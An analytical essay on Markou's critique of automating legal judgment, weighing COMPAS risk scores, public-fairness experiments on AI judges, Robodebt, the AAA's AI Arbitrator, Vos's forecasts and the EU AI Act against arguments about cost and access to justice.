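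Aidid and Alarie count reduced discretion among the main benefits of computational law, since discretion lets in inconsistency and prejudice. Markou denies that automation reduces discretion. Somebody still decides which features a program uses, where its thresholds lie, whose histories it learns from and how it handles exceptions. Officials also decide which product to buy and when to update it. He argues that these choices now settle many cases in advance, and that appeals hardly reach them.

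In Broward County, for example, ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of the men rated high risk were rearrested within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of the women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use, so the same label exaggerated a woman's risk compared with a man's. The choice of threshold also affected the results. When ProPublica counted only high scores as high risk, and not medium ones, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk, instead of about twice as likely. Using rearrest as the outcome was also a choice, because a new arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does.

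An appeal is a poor way to correct such choices because the court reviews one decision about one person, while a threshold that no judge chose affects thousands of people. The Wisconsin court concluded that COMPAS's use of gender promoted accuracy, even though the two sides could not agree on how the program used it. Markou adds that reform gets harder with time, because once an agency has organised its work around a system, changing a legal category can mean buying new software and retraining staff.

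Still, the court heard arguments about the design. ProPublica published its analysis in May 2016, and by July the court had cited it and ordered a warning about minority offenders. Secrecy also caused part of the difficulty, since the justices could have seen how an open program used gender.

The alternative is to rely on the discretion of individual judges, whose record is not reassuring. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported an experiment for the Federal Judicial Center in which fifty federal judges sentenced defendants from identical files. In one extortion case the prison terms ranged from three to twenty years. Such inconsistency is hard to see in ordinary court records because no two judges sentence the same person for the same crime. A program applies one threshold to everybody, so its errors are easier to count.

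Outsiders have tallied the results of COMPAS even though the program is secret. ProPublica obtained its data through a public records request, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare results for Hispanic and other defendants. Governments could go further by publishing the design choices behind such programs and letting the public object.

Markou calls this reply "not unreasonable", but says that anyone who makes it concedes that the decisive choices have moved and that democratic control over them would take substantial work to build. He seems right on both points, though neither is a reason to prefer a judge's unexplained habits. An audit also does less for the individual than an appeal, because it can show that a program wrongly labels too many people in some group without showing whether Loomis was one of them.

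### Whether people find AI judges fair

If legitimacy depends partly on what people expect of a court, experiments can test some of those expectations. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing or issued a decision that was easier to interpret, and in some conditions participants considered the AI proceedings no less fair than the human ones.

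More surprisingly, the gap came mostly from beliefs that human judges were more accurate and considered cases more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the litigant could speak, or whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective, mattered less. If that is right, better software might close much of the gap without becoming more like a person.

Later studies suggest that the role of the software matters too. In *Algorithms in the Court* (2023), Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel found that people thought it fairer for courts to use algorithms to gather information than to use them at later stages, such as choosing the decision. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2023), Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach studied decisions outside the courts, in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated fully automated decisions the least fair and decisions that combined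 machine predictions with heavy human involvement the most fair, ahead of decisions by humans alone.

The arrangement participants preferred is also the one in which Markou thinks a score can replace justification without anyone noticing. Participants who read a short description of a procedure could not tell whether this was happening. A hearing might raise a court's ratings even if nothing the litigant said could affect the result, and a court may be unpopular because it properly protected a widely hated defendant. These experiments are evidence against the prediction that the public will never accept a robot judge, but people can see a court as fair even if it has no right to their obedience.

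## Whether cheaper and faster justice warrants automation

Many people with a legal dispute never get a hearing. In *Not a Robot Judge*, Giacalone (2026) sees this as the real problem in many legal systems, where going to court is too expensive, slow or complicated for ordinary people. The optimists' best argument is that a robot judge should be compared with what these people get now, which is often no hearing at all.

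Aidid and Alarie strengthen this comparison by complaining that uncertain law favours the rich. Some critics fear that computation would make the law less predictable, but Aidid and Alarie reply that most people cannot predict it now. As Markou reports their argument, studies find that citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to say what the law is. They also accuse critics of elitism for defending complexity that benefits lawyers. One target is Frank Pasquale, who describes lawyers as members of a shared vocation rather than service providers.

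The charge of elitism is about motives more than arguments, and one could also question Alarie's motives, since his company sells legal software. Still, anyone who defends slow procedure should say who bears the burden of it.

Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the legal profession, wrote that if most AI companies' leaders are right about the pace of progress, "there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035". Nick Abrahams, a technology lawyer who co-founded an online legal service, quotes this forecast in the Law Gazette. He replies that Susskind suggested something similar in 2008 and that there are now more lawyers than ever, but this is weak evidence about today's much more capable software.

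Abrahams also expects AI to produce more disputes, which matters more for the courts. The US Treasury, for example, expected about 200 public comments on a cryptocurrency rule and received over 120,000 after campaigners released an app that generated them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, says in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026) that people's use of AI to draft claims has already increased the number reaching the County Court. Cheap advice could therefore lengthen the queue for a judge.

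### Unequal access and unequal control

Markou accepts the complaint about courts but denies that it justifies automation. Automation moves important choices to the people who design and buy the software. A litigant can at least argue in open court that a rule is unfair, but hardly anyone can take part in a procurement meeting. He concludes that automation would make an unequal system more unequal.

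This answer compares two different things, using a legal system and controlling it. A small builder with an unpaid bill wants a decision. A free and reliable program would provide one, even if the builder had no say in its design. Builders have little say in the rules of civil procedure either. So the answer works only if unequal control leads to worse treatment.

Markou gives a reason to expect that. Someone with one employer, one address and complete records fits the software's categories easily, but a person with irregular work and missing paperwork may receive a series of unfavourable decisions, none of them plainly wrong on its own. A court would at least let that person argue that the categories were the problem.

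Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that Markou mentions, shows how this can happen. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and demanded money back if the result did not match what the person had reported. Casual workers whose earnings varied from week to week could be billed for debts they did not owe. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt was cheaper and faster than checking each file, but it relied on a crude calculation, so its failure is weak evidence of how a good AI model would perform.

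### Theft and the uses of delay

Markou's deeper argument is that some of the slowness has a purpose. He starts from Luhmann's distinction between cognitive and normative expectations. People revise cognitive expectations when events prove them wrong. A commuter who expects the bus at nine, but keeps seeing it arrive at ten past, will start to expect it at ten past. People keep normative expectations even when events go against them. When somebody steals a bicycle, the rule against theft still holds, and the court treats the theft as a breach of it.

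Law must also be able to change its norms without dropping a rule every time somebody breaks it. In Markou's account, upholding and revising norms both take time, because people have to describe an event in legal terms, dispute the description and sometimes return to it years later. He uses the term "structured friction" for the features of procedure that allow this. He considers friction the form that law takes, not a drawback, so he thinks defenders of slow procedure concede too much when they argue, as they usually do, that legitimacy makes up for the delay.

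Markou argues that a legal order built on constant prediction would turn norms into cognitive expectations, which are revised when people don't meet them. As an invented example, suppose most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit. A court would treat each of them as breaking the rule until somebody with authority changed it. A program designed to keep traffic moving might raise the limit that afternoon. The new limit might be better, but nobody would have debated whether the residents deserved a quieter road.

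The argument is less convincing for software that only enforces rules. A speed camera that catches every offender upholds the norm more firmly than a police officer who catches a few, but it can't detect that the limit is wrong. Markou allows for this when he writes that compressing legal time sacrifices either the capacity to maintain norms or the capacity to revise them. A legislature could still change the limit, so instant enforcement does not have to stop the law from changing.

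### What "no longer law" means

Markou describes four changes that together produce engineered autopoiesis. An invented housing benefit claim can illustrate them. First, a database determines which of the claimant's circumstances count. A risk score then influences how officials treat the claim before anyone has decided it. Any objection from the claimant has to fit one of the system's categories. Finally, payments may stop as soon as the software detects a discrepancy, and any argument comes afterwards. Officials still sign decisions and tribunals still hear appeals, but much of the argument over how to describe the case has disappeared.

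Markou calls the result "no longer law", though he accepts that courts might treat all these decisions as valid. The phrase describes how the legal system sustains itself and changes. A reader who rejects Luhmann's theory can reasonably reply that a valid decision under a statute is law in the ordinary sense, even if a machine made it badly.

Markou also writes of "autopoiesis without jurists". He expressly says he is not predicting the end of the legal profession, although the phrase sounds like Susskind's forecast. By "jurist" he means a function that judges, advocates, academics and regulators can all perform.

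Either his worry or Susskind's forecast could therefore come true without the other. Vos says that clients already come to law firms to confirm what an AI has told them. If lawyers did mostly this, they could stay busy while contributing little to arguments about what the law means. Many lawyers could also lose their jobs while more people argued about the law for themselves. Vos also reports that many judges say AI has noticeably improved the submissions of people who represent themselves.

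Nothing in Markou's argument rules out using software to widen access to justice without a robot judge. A program that helps a tenant explain why an eviction is unlawful adds to the legal contest Markou wants to protect.

### Five principles for legal software

Besides the rule that an automated output may never replace reasons, Markou proposes five principles:

1. People must be able to challenge the infrastructure as well as its outputs. That includes the software's categories, thresholds and exceptions, and the challenge must not depend on the operator's cooperation.
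2. Procedures must leave time for contest, for example through a compulsory review period between detecting a breach and punishing it. He accepts that emergencies may justify speed, but wants designers to argue for it.
3. Detection, decision and enforcement must stay separate, and a legally responsible person must act at each step. This includes the right to a second system, which means review by a different body using a different system.
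4. The public must have some control over measurement. Choosing what to measure and whose data to use deserves scrutiny comparable to that of other legal changes, though not a vote on every technical detail.
5. Procedure must leave room for accounts that do not fit a standard form. If the available categories are inadequate, people should be able to raise that as a legal claim instead of having officials dismiss it as user error.

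He calls the principles conservative and says he is proposing no new institutions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the second system, since a government would often have to set up or pay for the other reviewing body. He admits that such a review would cost more than an internal appeal, which matters because the debate began with the complaint that justice already costs too much.

An existing English procedure suggests that courts can automate some decisions and keep human review without losing much of the saving. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes the online service for money claims, where an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay. Anyone dissatisfied can ask a human judge to reconsider. Most of the saving remains if few people ask for a judge. The arrangement suits an admitted debt, where only the timetable is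 in question, better than a dispute over whether anyone owes the money.

### Friction and backlog

Courts still need a way to decide which delays to keep. A tenant can use a six-week delay to gather evidence and answer the landlord's case, which could change the result, but a six-month wait for an available judge adds nothing to the argument and may force the tenant to give up.

Markou's definition of structured friction seems to cover only the six weeks, since it refers to procedural time along with reasons, interpretation and revision. Elsewhere he writes more loosely. He includes the "costliness of contestation" among the frictions people usually defend, and says that the burdens the optimists want to remove, including delay, are "constitutive of legality". Read literally, this would make even delay caused by a shortage of judges part of what makes law work. He surely does not mean that,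 but he never separates such delay from the time that procedure requires. He leaves the question of where to draw the line to institutions and politics.

A workable test would be whether anyone could use the time that automation would save to affect the decision. Under this test, courts could use software to organise files, find documents and schedule hearings, but parties would keep the right to reply. Courts could also appoint more judges, a remedy that needs no AI. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* includes the argument that appointing more federal judges is the easy way to make American courts more efficient. That would shorten the queue but do little for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

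For those people, Markou calls for "institutional resources" to address inequality within the existing legal order, but does not say what they would be or who would fund them. The biggest gap in his answer to Aidid and Alarie is that his principles mostly protect people whose cases a system is already handling. A right to a second system, for example, does very little for somebody who never starts a case.

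### The AI Arbitrator

Arbitration, in which parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, now offers a practical test. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation, launched the AI Arbitrator. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained the tool on the association's own construction awards. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents. It now also takes commercial cases of that kind, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*.

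Both parties must agree to use the software. It summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, but the parties never see the analysis or the draft. A human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the award, so the tool is not a robot judge, despite its name.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the AAA when it launched the tool, argues that it can widen access to justice. In her interview with Feiner, she says that most small and medium businesses in the United States cannot afford legal help and that one dispute can ruin them. She adds that parties like being asked whether the software has understood their case, because it makes them feel heard. But she thinks criminal cases and citizens' claims against the government should always stay in public courts.

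There are few results so far. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The American Arbitration Association now cites "early results" for construction cases, with decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster and savings of at least 35 per cent, but does not say how many cases they cover. It had earlier told Feiner that it expected the time to fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. None of these figures measures whether the awards were right.

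Markou's paper does not discuss the AI Arbitrator or Vos's lecture, so applying his principles to them goes beyond what he wrote. The tool does fairly well on two of the principles, because a responsible person issues the award and the parties can state their case in their own words. It does worse on allowing challenges to the infrastructure, because the parties can correct the summary of their claims but not the analysis of the issues that the arbitrator receives. A private organisation also controls the training data and the design, so the public has no say in choosing the measurements. Whether the human arbitrator counts as a second system depends on how independently he or she works through the dispute.

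Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes, doubts that this independence would last. A summary reflects choices about which delays or notices matter, and those choices influence how the arbitrator reads everything afterwards. If the drafts are usually plausible, a busy arbitrator has little reason to reconstruct the case from the documents, and may turn from an author into an editor or even a publisher. Meliniotis would therefore bar software from summarising the parties' submissions. This ban is stricter than Markou's rule and would remove most of the savings. A court might prefer to check how often arbitrators change the drafts, and whether they decide differently when they read the documents first.

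Courts may not catch the mistakes that get through. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes law professor David Horton as saying that American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award. Ordinary arbitration has the same weakness, so two businesses that choose the AI version give up little extra protection. However, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

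Consent will mean less if the tool spreads. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend it to consumer and employment disputes. People in these disputes have often agreed to arbitration through a clause in a standard contract. A worker who signed such a contract to get a job has not chosen the software in the way that two construction companies might.

### Vos on routine cases

Vos expects something similar in public courts. He thinks that within 15 or 20 years "basic economics" will require machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions, and that the machines will be as reliable as human judges. Courts would at first use them only with the parties' agreement, but acceptance would quickly become routine because the machines would be so much faster and cheaper. One of his examples is calculating damages for personal injury, which he considers largely mechanical once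 a program has access to all the recent awards. Human judges would keep the right to decide the most difficult and important cases.

This division leaves the law's development to people, which should appeal to Markou. But somebody has to decide which cases are routine. A program that started from the drivers' written contracts could have classed the claim against Uber as routine, and the claim became a landmark only because the drivers kept arguing. If most people accept a quick answer from a machine, fewer such cases will reach the judges whose job is to change the law. A right to take any case to a human judge would help if people could afford to use it.

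Vos agrees that people need time, but he places it after the decision. He says machines decide quickly while people are slow to understand and accept the results, so lawyers will have to guide them. This time helps the loser live with the decision, whereas for Markou time matters because the loser may still change the result.

Meliniotis explains that the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps courts or arbitrators interpret facts and law. The resulting duties, such as human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027 under an amendment reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Under the Act's preamble, final decisions must also remain a human activity. The Act does not bind English courts, so Vos's plan could go ahead there in a form that the EU's rules would discourage.

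### Whether law is worth preferring

Even if automated judgment would no longer be law, as Markou argues, it could still serve people better than law does, with quicker, cheaper decisions and fewer injustices. Markou concedes that instant directives might be better on the merits than legal reasoning, and he says that whether societies should want law, in Luhmann's sense, is open to debate and worth debating. If he is right, Aidid and Alarie have to defend their proposal as a replacement for law instead of an improvement to it, but they might still succeed.

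Yet Markou also says that societies should refuse the proposal because it is no longer law, so he needs a further reason to value law. He takes one from the legal theorist Gunther Teubner. On this view, modern societies can handle very different problems because law, science and the economy each work in their own way, and societies lose that ability when one way of working takes over the others. For example, the economy would be taking over law if a court sold its verdicts to the highest bidder. Markou admits that computation is not a social system like the economy, but thinks that it could take over law with similar effects. This may be a good reason for a society to be careful, but it does not help a builder who cannot afford to sue.

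Markou's point that automated systems get harder to reform over time is a more practical reason for caution about automation. A system that an agency depends on produces the data used to justify keeping it, and other ways of describing people's situations become harder to see. An automated substitute for a court could then stop serving people well without anyone being able to show it. This is a strong reason to keep courts where people can challenge the system's categories, but a much weaker reason to deny a cheap automated decision to someone who would otherwise get no decision at all.
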